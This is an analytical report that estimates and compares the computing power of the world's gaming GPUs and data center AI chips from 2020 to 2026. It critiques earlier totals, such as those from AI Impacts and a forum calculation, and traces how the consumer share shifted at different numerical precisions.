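AI Impacts calculated the figure for GPUs alone, 3.95 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, by multiplying yearly spending by 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar and by the fraction of chips surviving. The consulting firms' spending figures covered only 2017 to 2022, so AI Impacts filled in the other years by assuming slow growth before 2017 and fast growth afterward.

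The TPU figure is small and based on little evidence. Google had disclosed the capacity of only one data center, in Oklahoma, which had 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. AI Impacts assumed that seven Google data centers had equal numbers of TPUs, but that some of the TPUs were older, slower models. This gave a total of 2.9 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s.

AI Impacts checked the total against the training of Google's language model PaLM, which took 2.56 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP over 64 days, an average of 4.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. That is about 0.01% of the total, which AI Impacts considered plausible. But 0.1% or 0.001% would also have seemed plausible, so the check could not have caught a tenfold error. The check also compares a sustained speed with a total that probably reflects peak speed.

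The AI Impacts range has a different meaning from the one calculated above. AI Impacts combined its lowest choices for spending, price trend and lifetime for the lower limit and its highest for the upper, which gives a wider range than independent errors would justify. But neither limit allows for mistakes in the consulting firms' figures, and AI Impacts warned that the details of the firms' methods might change the result substantially in either direction.

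If there were as many gaming GPUs in early 2023 as in 2026, and their average speed has risen 15% a year since, their capacity in early 2023 was about 3.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. That is 90% of AI Impacts' total for all GPUs, which leaves only 10% for the other kinds. Makers have recently shipped about 57 million integrated GPUs a quarter, or about 1.4 billion over six years at that rate. Even at 1 teraFLOP/s each, those would add 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s.

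AI Impacts' central figure was therefore probably too low for everything it was meant to cover, though the higher total is still well within AI Impacts' range. Spending is an especially poor guide to integrated GPUs, because they usually come inside a processor and have no separate price. The figure happens to be about right for gaming cards alone.

### A forum estimate built on 12 million cards

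A much shorter calculation, posted on a discussion forum in about 2021, put the capacity of all GPUs in active use below 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. It multiplied 12 million graphics cards a year by five years and by 20 teraFLOP/s, the 16-bit speed of the general-purpose cores in an RTX 2080, which the author took as a typical card. It left out laptops but was meant to include data centers.

The 12 million is almost certainly a quarterly figure. Makers shipped about 12 million boards a quarter in 2021, and they shipped 31 million even in 2023, the weakest year since at least 2015. Peddie's headlines give the latest quarter's shipments, which a reader can easily mistake for a yearly total.

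The total for 2016 through 2020 is about 219 million boards, not 60 million. At 20 teraFLOP/s each, they would provide 4.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, well above the author's upper limit.

The figure of 20 teraFLOP/s was too high for a typical card, because the RTX 2080 was an expensive model and many of the GTX cards then in use gained no speed from 16-bit numbers. Projecting the 2026 average back five years, assuming growth of 15% to 20% a year, and applying the same correction of 0.85 gives 7 to 9 teraFLOP/s at 32 bits. For 219 million boards, the total is between 1.6 and 2.0 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. The count was too low by a factor of 3.7 and the speed was too high by a factor of more than two, so the errors mostly canceled.

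The five-year cutoff was the soundest part of the calculation. The author justified it by exponential growth in the industry, but the growth has been in the speed of each board, and the number shipped each year has been roughly flat for a decade. In the six-year case for 2026, boards shipped since the start of 2022 account for about 85% of the desktop capacity, so a five-year cutoff leaves out only about 15%.

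### Totals from 2025 and 2026

More recent totals measure related quantities, not the capacity of gaming GPUs. AMD's *From CES 2026 to Yottaflops* (2026) put the world's AI computing capacity in 2022 at about one zettaflop (10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s) and forecast that it would reach yottaflops (10<sup>24</sup> FLOP/s) within five years. The accompanying graphic showed a 10,000-fold increase.

One zettaflop equals about a million H100s if AMD meant dense 16-bit speed, or half a million if it meant 8-bit. If the 2022 figure is for 16-bit numbers and the future one is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity, the change of unit accounts for a factor of eight in the increase. A reader who compares the 32-bit total for gaming GPUs with the 2022 figure, which probably refers to tensor cores, could also wrongly conclude that gaming GPUs had several times the world's AI capacity that year.

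The 30 gigawatts that Tim Sweeney claimed for Fortnite players needs even more conversion. Wccftech traces the number to a monthly player base of 110 to 120 million, which works out to about 260 watts per player, a reasonable figure for a gaming computer in use. If every player's machine were as fast as an RTX 4060, the machines would together reach 1.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s at 32 bits, or 30% of the central estimate for all gaming GPUs. Many of the machines are consoles, so only part of that capacity belongs in a count of gaming GPUs.

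Other totals can be close to the central estimate by coincidence. Anderson's estimate of 6,000 exaFLOP/s for consumer computers in 2019 is 4% above the 2026 figure for gaming GPUs, but most of the computers it covers had no gaming card.

| Source | Date of total | FLOP/s | Hardware | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson | 2019 | 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> | Consumer desktops and laptops | Not stated |
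| Forum estimate | About 2021 | Under 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> | All GPUs except laptops | 16-bit |
| AMD | 2022 | About 10<sup>21</sup> | AI computing | Not stated |
| AI Impacts | Early 2023 | 3.98 × 10<sup>21</sup> | All GPUs and TPUs | Mostly 32-bit |
| Central estimate above | September 2026 | 5.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> | Gaming GPUs | 32-bit |

### What to ask about any total

Readers need to know which cards such a total includes before using it. Counting laptops adds about 30% to the 32-bit capacity of desktop cards, and counting integrated GPUs and data center chips can add much more. For a total based on unit counts, it also helps to check whether the shipments cover a quarter or a year.

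An estimate's date matters less for gaming cards than for AI chips. Gaming capacity grows by perhaps 15% a year if the number of cards is steady, so a two-year-old total is about a quarter too low. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so a two-year-old total for those chips would be too low by a factor of ten.

Many totals have no stated lifetime, but the calculation usually implies one. Adding up five years of shipments, as the forum author did, is the same as assuming that every card lasts exactly five years.

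A total in FLOP/s means little unless readers know its numerical precision and, at 16 bits or below, whether it is a dense figure or includes sparsity. Nearly all totals use peak speed. At 40% utilization, the 12 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s of dense 16-bit capacity would fall to about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup>.

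## How the consumer share of world computing power has changed since 2020

At the end of 2020, gaming GPUs accounted for about 95% of the combined 8-bit computing power of gaming GPUs and data center AI chips. By September 2026, their share had fallen to about a third, though they still accounted for more than three-quarters of the combined 32-bit computing power. These shares depend on separate estimates of the consumer and data center stocks.

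### How Epoch AI estimates the data center stock

Most makers of AI chips do not publish how many they sell, but their revenue gives an indirect measure. Nvidia reports quarterly revenue from "Compute," which covers AI chips and servers and excludes gaming cards. The methodology of Epoch AI converts this revenue into chips, one model at a time:

chips sold = compute revenue × model's share of revenue / average price per chip

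Nvidia's compute revenue was $38.9 billion from about February 2023 to January 2024. Epoch AI attributes about 80% of it to the H100 and uses an average price of about $30,700, which gives roughly one million H100s.

Price is the least certain of these inputs. Published H100 prices range from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some are for a bare chip and others are the price of a whole server divided by its number of GPUs. The 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* typically extend by a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the central estimate.

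Epoch AI uses different methods for other chipmakers. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's statements and divides it by the production cost per chip plus Broadcom's margin. The Amazon figures rely mainly on a company disclosure about one chip, Trainium2, and the Huawei figures on analysts' estimates. Epoch AI has the most confidence in its Nvidia figures and the least in its Amazon figures.

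These estimates start in 2022. For earlier years, the best source is an older series from Epoch AI that covers only Nvidia. Epoch AI starts with a list of known data centers and the GPUs in each. Those data centers account for only about 20% of Nvidia's data center sales, so Epoch AI scales up the counts to match Nvidia's revenue, assuming that unlisted data centers bought the same mix of GPUs. It then multiplies the count of each model by its 16-bit speed and subtracts GPUs that have probably failed.

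### The test against Nvidia's own count

Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) and 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October, excluding China. Huang counted each of the two pieces of silicon in a Blackwell package as a GPU, so the comparable Blackwell figure is 3 million packages.

| | Nvidia's statement | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
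|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper GPUs | 4.0 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell GPUs | 3.0 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
| Both | 7.0 million | 6.8 million | −2% |
| Both, in H100e | 11.6 million | 10.7 million | −7% |

The two errors nearly cancel in the number of chips but less so in computing power, because Epoch AI counts a Blackwell GPU as about 2.5 H100e. An error of 7% is still small compared with the uncertainty in the consumer total, which could be off by a factor of 1.37.

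The Hopper comparison is partly circular because Epoch AI raised its assumed prices for 2024 and 2025 partly because of Huang's statement. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue to Hopper, whereas Huang put the figure at $100 billion. At Huang's implied price of $25,000 per chip, $126 billion would have bought 5 million chips. The higher assumed prices brought the model's estimate closer to Huang's 4 million.

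The model does worse on the Blackwell comparison, which is a better test. Epoch AI suggests that its Blackwell prices may be too high or that it assigned too much revenue to Hopper. In a later article, Epoch AI estimated 3.4 million Blackwell GPUs by the end of 2025, which is consistent with Huang's October figure of 3 million.

### The data center stock from 2020 to 2026

The table shows the Nvidia-only series beside the newer one, which covers all the largest makers. The newer totals through September 2025 are sums of the central estimates in a January 2026 table from Epoch AI.

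| Date | Nvidia only (dense 16-bit FLOP/s) | Largest makers, chips sold since 2022 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2020 | 1.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> | |
| End of 2020 | 1.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> | |
| End of 2022 | 8.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 0.3 million |
| End of 2024 | 3.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 6.9 million |
| Mid-2025 | | 12.6 million |
| September 2025 | | 16.5 million |
| End of 2025 | | About 20 million |
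| Mid-2026 | | About 33 million |
| September 2026 | | About 43 million |

Epoch AI released the newer data on January 8, 2026, and announced a total of more than 15 million H100e, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives the figure of 20 million for the end of 2025.

The last two rows are calculations. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Applying that growth to the mid-2025 total gives 33 million H100e for mid-2026. Starting instead from 20 million at the end of 2025, and assuming that sales in each quarter of 2026 were 2.5 times those of a year earlier, gives 34 million. The same assumption puts third-quarter sales at 9.7 million H100e, for a total of about 43 million by the end of September.

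Two other figures support the estimate for that quarter. Broadcom's TPU shipments grew from 0.8 million to 2 million H100e in the year to the third quarter of 2026, also a 2.5-fold increase. Jon Peddie Research counted 3.75 million data center accelerators shipped in the quarter, so each would average 2.6 H100e, close to the value of a Blackwell GPU.

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. The better-known figure of 3.3-fold a year is an average since 2022, so applying it to the mid-2025 total would overestimate the mid-2026 stock by about a quarter. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also reflect a lull between products, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by July 2026.

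### Joining the two series

The Nvidia-only series measures 16-bit speed and subtracts failed chips. The all-maker series measures 8-bit speed, does not subtract failed chips, and has no data for Amazon, AMD or Huawei before 2024.

The two series agree reasonably well where they overlap. At the end of 2024, the Nvidia-only total of 3.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s equals 3.9 million H100s at 16-bit precision. Nvidia's entries in the all-maker series add up to 4.7 million H100e, including half a million from early Blackwell GPUs that the older series lacks.

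The two series agree less well for 2022. The older one implies that Nvidia's stock grew by about 530,000 H100e that year, but the newer one gives sales of only 270,000. Different price assumptions probably explain much of the gap. The older method assumes that a GPU's price falls by 30% a year, so the same revenue corresponds to more chips, whereas the newer one uses a price of about $12,000 for an A100 throughout.

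The shares below use the Nvidia-only series for 2020 and 2022 and the all-maker series for 2024 and 2026. Some of the apparent growth between 2022 and 2024 comes from adding other makers, which supplied about a third of the 2024 total. Epoch AI notes that Google's TPUs may have provided as much computing power as Nvidia's chips, so the Nvidia-only figures could be far too low for the whole industry. The 2024 total leaves out chips sold before 2022, but including them would add at most 5%.

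### The consumer stock in earlier years

If desktop boards last six years on average, about 263 million were in use at the end of 2020, 260 million at the end of 2022, 237 million at the end of 2024 and 241 million in September 2026. The 2020 figure assumes shipments of 45 million a year before 2015. Adding 55% for laptops gives about 408, 403, 367 and 374 million gaming GPUs on those dates. Because the number has barely changed, the estimate of past computing power depends mostly on how fast the cards were.

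Projecting the 2026 speed backward at a constant 15% a year gives too high a figure for 2020. It puts the average desktop card at the end of that year at 9.7 teraFLOP/s, faster than the average RTX 20 card (8.0), when the RTX 30 series had only just gone on sale and most people still had GTX cards. Speeds rose faster than 15% a year in the early 2020s, partly because the RTX 30 series had many more 32-bit cores.

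A better method assigns each year's boards a mix of generations, using the speeds from the 2026 survey:

| Boards shipped | Assumed mix | 32-bit speed (teraFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2019 | All GTX | 4.3 |
| 2019 and 2020 | Half GTX, half RTX 20 | 6.2 |
| 2021 and 2022 | Two-thirds RTX 30, one-third the 2019–2020 mix | 13.3 |
| 2023 and 2024 | Two-thirds RTX 40, one-third RTX 30 | 26.6 |
| 2025 and 2026 | Two-thirds RTX 50, one-third RTX 40 | 33.0 |

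The fractions are guesses, but they can be checked against the survey for September 2026. For that month, they give an average of 22.5 teraFLOP/s for desktop boards in use, 4% above the survey's 21.6. The result is within 1% of the survey at 16 bits but 16% too high at 8 bits, because AMD cards sold before 2025 are slow at 8-bit arithmetic or do not support it on tensor cores. Scaling every year's result so that September 2026 matches the worked estimate removes these errors for that month and reduces them for earlier dates.

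The new figures are lower than the earlier projections that assumed constant growth. Gaming capacity in early 2023 was about 2.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s at 32 bits, rather than 3.6 × 10<sup>21</sup>, and the 219 million boards shipped from 2016 through 2020 had about 0.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, rather than 1.6 to 2.0 × 10<sup>21</sup>. Adding 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s for integrated GPUs to the early 2023 gaming figure brings the total to within 10% of AI Impacts' figure for GPUs of all kinds, which now looks about right instead of too low.

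### The consumer share at each precision

The comparison also requires 32-bit figures for data center chips. According to Nvidia's specifications, 16-bit tensor speed is 8 times 32-bit speed on the V100, its main data center chip before the A100, and 16 times on the A100. For chips sold from 2022 through 2024, the table uses the H100's ratio of 67 teraFLOP/s per H100e. For later chips, it uses the B200's ratio of 33 teraFLOP/s per H100e. The table applies Nvidia's ratios to other makers' chips as well. The 8-bit figures for 2020 and 2022 are twice the 16-bit figures. This slightly favors data centers, because the V100's tensor cores have no 8-bit mode.

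| Capacity in 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s | End of 2020 | End of 2022 | End of 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming GPUs, 32-bit | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Data center chips, 32-bit | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 1.7 |
| **Consumer share, 32-bit** | **99%** | **97%** | **89%** | **77%** |
| Gaming GPUs, dense 16-bit | 2.6 | 4.9 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Data center chips, dense 16-bit | 0.14 | 0.85 | 6.8 | 42.5 |
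| **Consumer share, 16-bit** | **95%** | **85%** | **54%** | **22%** |
| Gaming GPUs, dense 8-bit | 5.1 | 14.4 | 26.6 | 43.1 |
| Data center chips, dense 8-bit | 0.27 | 1.7 | 13.7 | 85 |
| **Consumer share, 8-bit** | **95%** | **89%** | **66%** | **34%** |

Consumers can hold a large majority of the world's computing power at 32 bits and a minority at 8 bits at the same time, because going from 32 to 8 bits multiplies the capacity of gaming GPUs by about 7 and that of data center chips by about 50. Designers of data center chips have devoted most of each new generation's extra silicon to low-precision matrix multiplication and have hardly raised 32-bit speed since the H100. Gaming cards still need fast 32-bit arithmetic to draw images.

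The consumer share is lowest at 16 bits because the 16-bit figures assume 32-bit accumulation, which halves the speed of GeForce cards. This assumption makes the 16-bit share more realistic for training AI models.

Across the plausible range of estimates, gaming GPUs have more than half of the total capacity at 32 bits and less than half at 8 bits. If every data center chip had the H100's 67 teraFLOP/s of 32-bit speed per H100e, data centers would have 2.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, and even the lowest estimate for gaming GPUs, 4.2 × 10<sup>21</sup>, would be 59% of the total. At 8 bits, the highest estimate for gaming GPUs is 30 million H100e, or 41% of the total. For that to be half, data center capacity would have to be about 30% below its central estimate.

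The early shares are less certain, but there is little doubt that consumers held the majority. If only a quarter of the boards shipped in 2019 and 2020 were RTX cards, the 8-bit share at the end of 2020 would be 90%. Doubling the data center figure to allow for TPUs would also give 90%. Making both changes would lower the share to about 82%.

Data centers overtook gaming GPUs in 16-bit computing power in early 2025. In 8-bit computing power, the two were about equal at the end of September 2025, at 16.5 million H100e each. Error in the consumer total could move the September date by about five months either way.

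Counting only working chips gives a later date for data centers overtaking gaming GPUs, because data centers need time to install what they buy. Assuming a three-month installation delay, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were running in data centers at the end of 2025. Gaming GPUs totaled nearly 18 million H100e by then, so data centers would have overtaken them in early 2026. The same delay would raise the consumer share in September 2026 from 34% to 40%.

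Ownership of data center computing power is also far more concentrated than ownership of gaming GPUs. Epoch AI expected the largest site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, to reach about 1.1 million H100e in July 2026, as much computing power as 19 million average gaming GPUs.

### Why the share fell

Data center capacity can grow through more chips or faster ones. Comparing Nvidia's sales in the third quarters of 2022 and 2025 separates these effects. The gaming columns use annual shipments and the mix of GPU generations above.

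| | Data center, Q3 2022 | Data center, Q3 2025 | Growth | Gaming boards, 2022 | Gaming boards, 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 221,000 | 1.03 million | 4.7× | 37.9 million | 44.3 million | 1.2× |
| 8-bit speed per unit | 0.33 H100e | 2.3 H100e | 6.9× | 111 teraFLOP/s | 265 teraFLOP/s | 2.4× |
| Capacity sold | 74,000 H100e | 2.4 million H100e | 32× | | | 2.8× |

Faster chips account for slightly more than half of the data center growth, but gaming cards also got faster, which offset part of that gain. Relative to gaming boards, shipments of Nvidia's data center chips grew 4-fold and their speed grew 2.9-fold. Flat gaming shipments therefore affected the consumer share more than the difference in speed did. If gaming shipments had also grown 4.7-fold, the computing power of data center sales would have grown only 2.9 times as much as that of gaming sales over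 the three years.

The gain in speed is smaller at other precisions. At 32 bits, the average Nvidia data center chip sold became only about 3.5 times as fast, which is another reason the consumer share has held up at that precision.

Chips have also become faster partly because each one sold contains more silicon. Epoch AI puts the price of an A100 at about $12,000 and a Blackwell B300 at $43,000. The B300 has 8 times the 8-bit speed for 3.6 times the price, so a dollar buys 2.2 times as much speed. Total capacity grew mainly because buyers spent much more.

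Google's growth in computing power over the past year came almost entirely from faster chips. Epoch AI's figures show about 780,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2025 and roughly 800,000 a year later, but the computing power of the average TPU rose from 1 to 2.5 H100e.

By September 2025, makers had sold about 19 million of the AI chips covered by Epoch AI's data, or one for every 19 gaming GPUs in use. The two groups had about the same total computing capacity because the average AI chip was roughly 19 times as fast at 8-bit precision.

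### Nvidia's revenue as a second indicator

Nvidia sells most of both kinds of chip, so its accounts show the same shift without assumptions about lifetimes or precision. The data center figures from fiscal 2023 onward come from Epoch AI's methodology, and the rest from Nvidia's financial results.

| Fiscal year | Approximate period | Gaming revenue (billions) | Data center revenue (billions) | Gaming share of the two |
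|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | February 2020 to January 2021 | $7.8 | $6.7 | 54% |
| 2022 | February 2021 to January 2022 | $12.5 | $10.6 | 54% |
| 2023 | February 2022 to January 2023 | $9.1 | $15.0 | 38% |
| 2024 | February 2023 to January 2024 | $10.4 | $47.5 | 18% |
| 2025 | February 2024 to January 2025 | $11.4 | $115.3 | 9% |
| 2026, first three quarters | February to October 2025 | About $12 | $131.4 | 9% |

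Data center revenue first exceeded gaming revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2020, by $1.75 billion to $1.65 billion. Gaming revenue was then higher for almost two years, helped by the mining boom. Data center revenue moved ahead for good in the quarter that ended on May 1, 2022, by $3.75 billion to $3.62 billion.

Around the start of 2024, new data center chips began to add more 8-bit computing capacity than new gaming GPUs, with each group adding about 0.9 million H100e a quarter. The total capacity of data center chips did not catch up with that of gaming GPUs until autumn 2025, more than three years after data center revenue caught up with gaming revenue.

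The delay arises partly because a dollar spent on H100s buys about a quarter as much 8-bit speed as a dollar spent on RTX 3060s, and partly because gamers already had a large stock of cards from earlier years. Revenue is therefore an early sign of a shift in computing power but a poor measure of its size. In fiscal 2025, gaming was 9% of the two revenues combined, yet gaming GPUs held 66% of the 8-bit capacity at the end of 2024.

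The revenue figures are also imperfect. Networking equipment has recently made up 15% to 20% of data center revenue, and Nvidia's gaming revenue excludes AMD's cards and the margins of board makers and shops.

### What "world computing power" leaves out

The shares above compare only two kinds of hardware and leave out ordinary processors, integrated graphics, phones, game consoles and workstations. They also exclude AI chips from makers that Epoch AI does not track, though the companies it does track account for the large majority of AI computing capacity.

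*The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) gives much broader estimates, covering the capacity of the world's computers from 1986 to 2007. General-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> instructions a second in 2007, and their capacity had grown by 58% a year. Personal computers held about two-thirds of that total, game consoles about a quarter, and phones most of the rest. Servers and supercomputers had a few percent.

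That total can't be compared directly with the totals for 2020 to 2026. It counts instructions, and one instruction can perform several floating-point operations or none. Hilbert and López also counted GPUs separately, as application-specific hardware, and many of the personal computers belonged to businesses. Still, the inventory shows that devices in homes and offices held nearly all general-purpose computing power shortly before data centers began their rapid growth.

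By a rough calculation, including the omitted devices would lower gaming GPUs' share of today's 32-bit computing power from 77% to about 41%, while gaming GPUs and the added devices together would have 88%. This assumes that 4 billion phones average 1 teraFLOP/s at 32 bits and that 150 million recent consoles average 8. The phones would then add 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, the consoles 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> and integrated GPUs perhaps another 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup>. The phone and console figures are round assumptions, but any realistic values would lower the share of gaming GPUs and raise that of consumer hardware as a whole.
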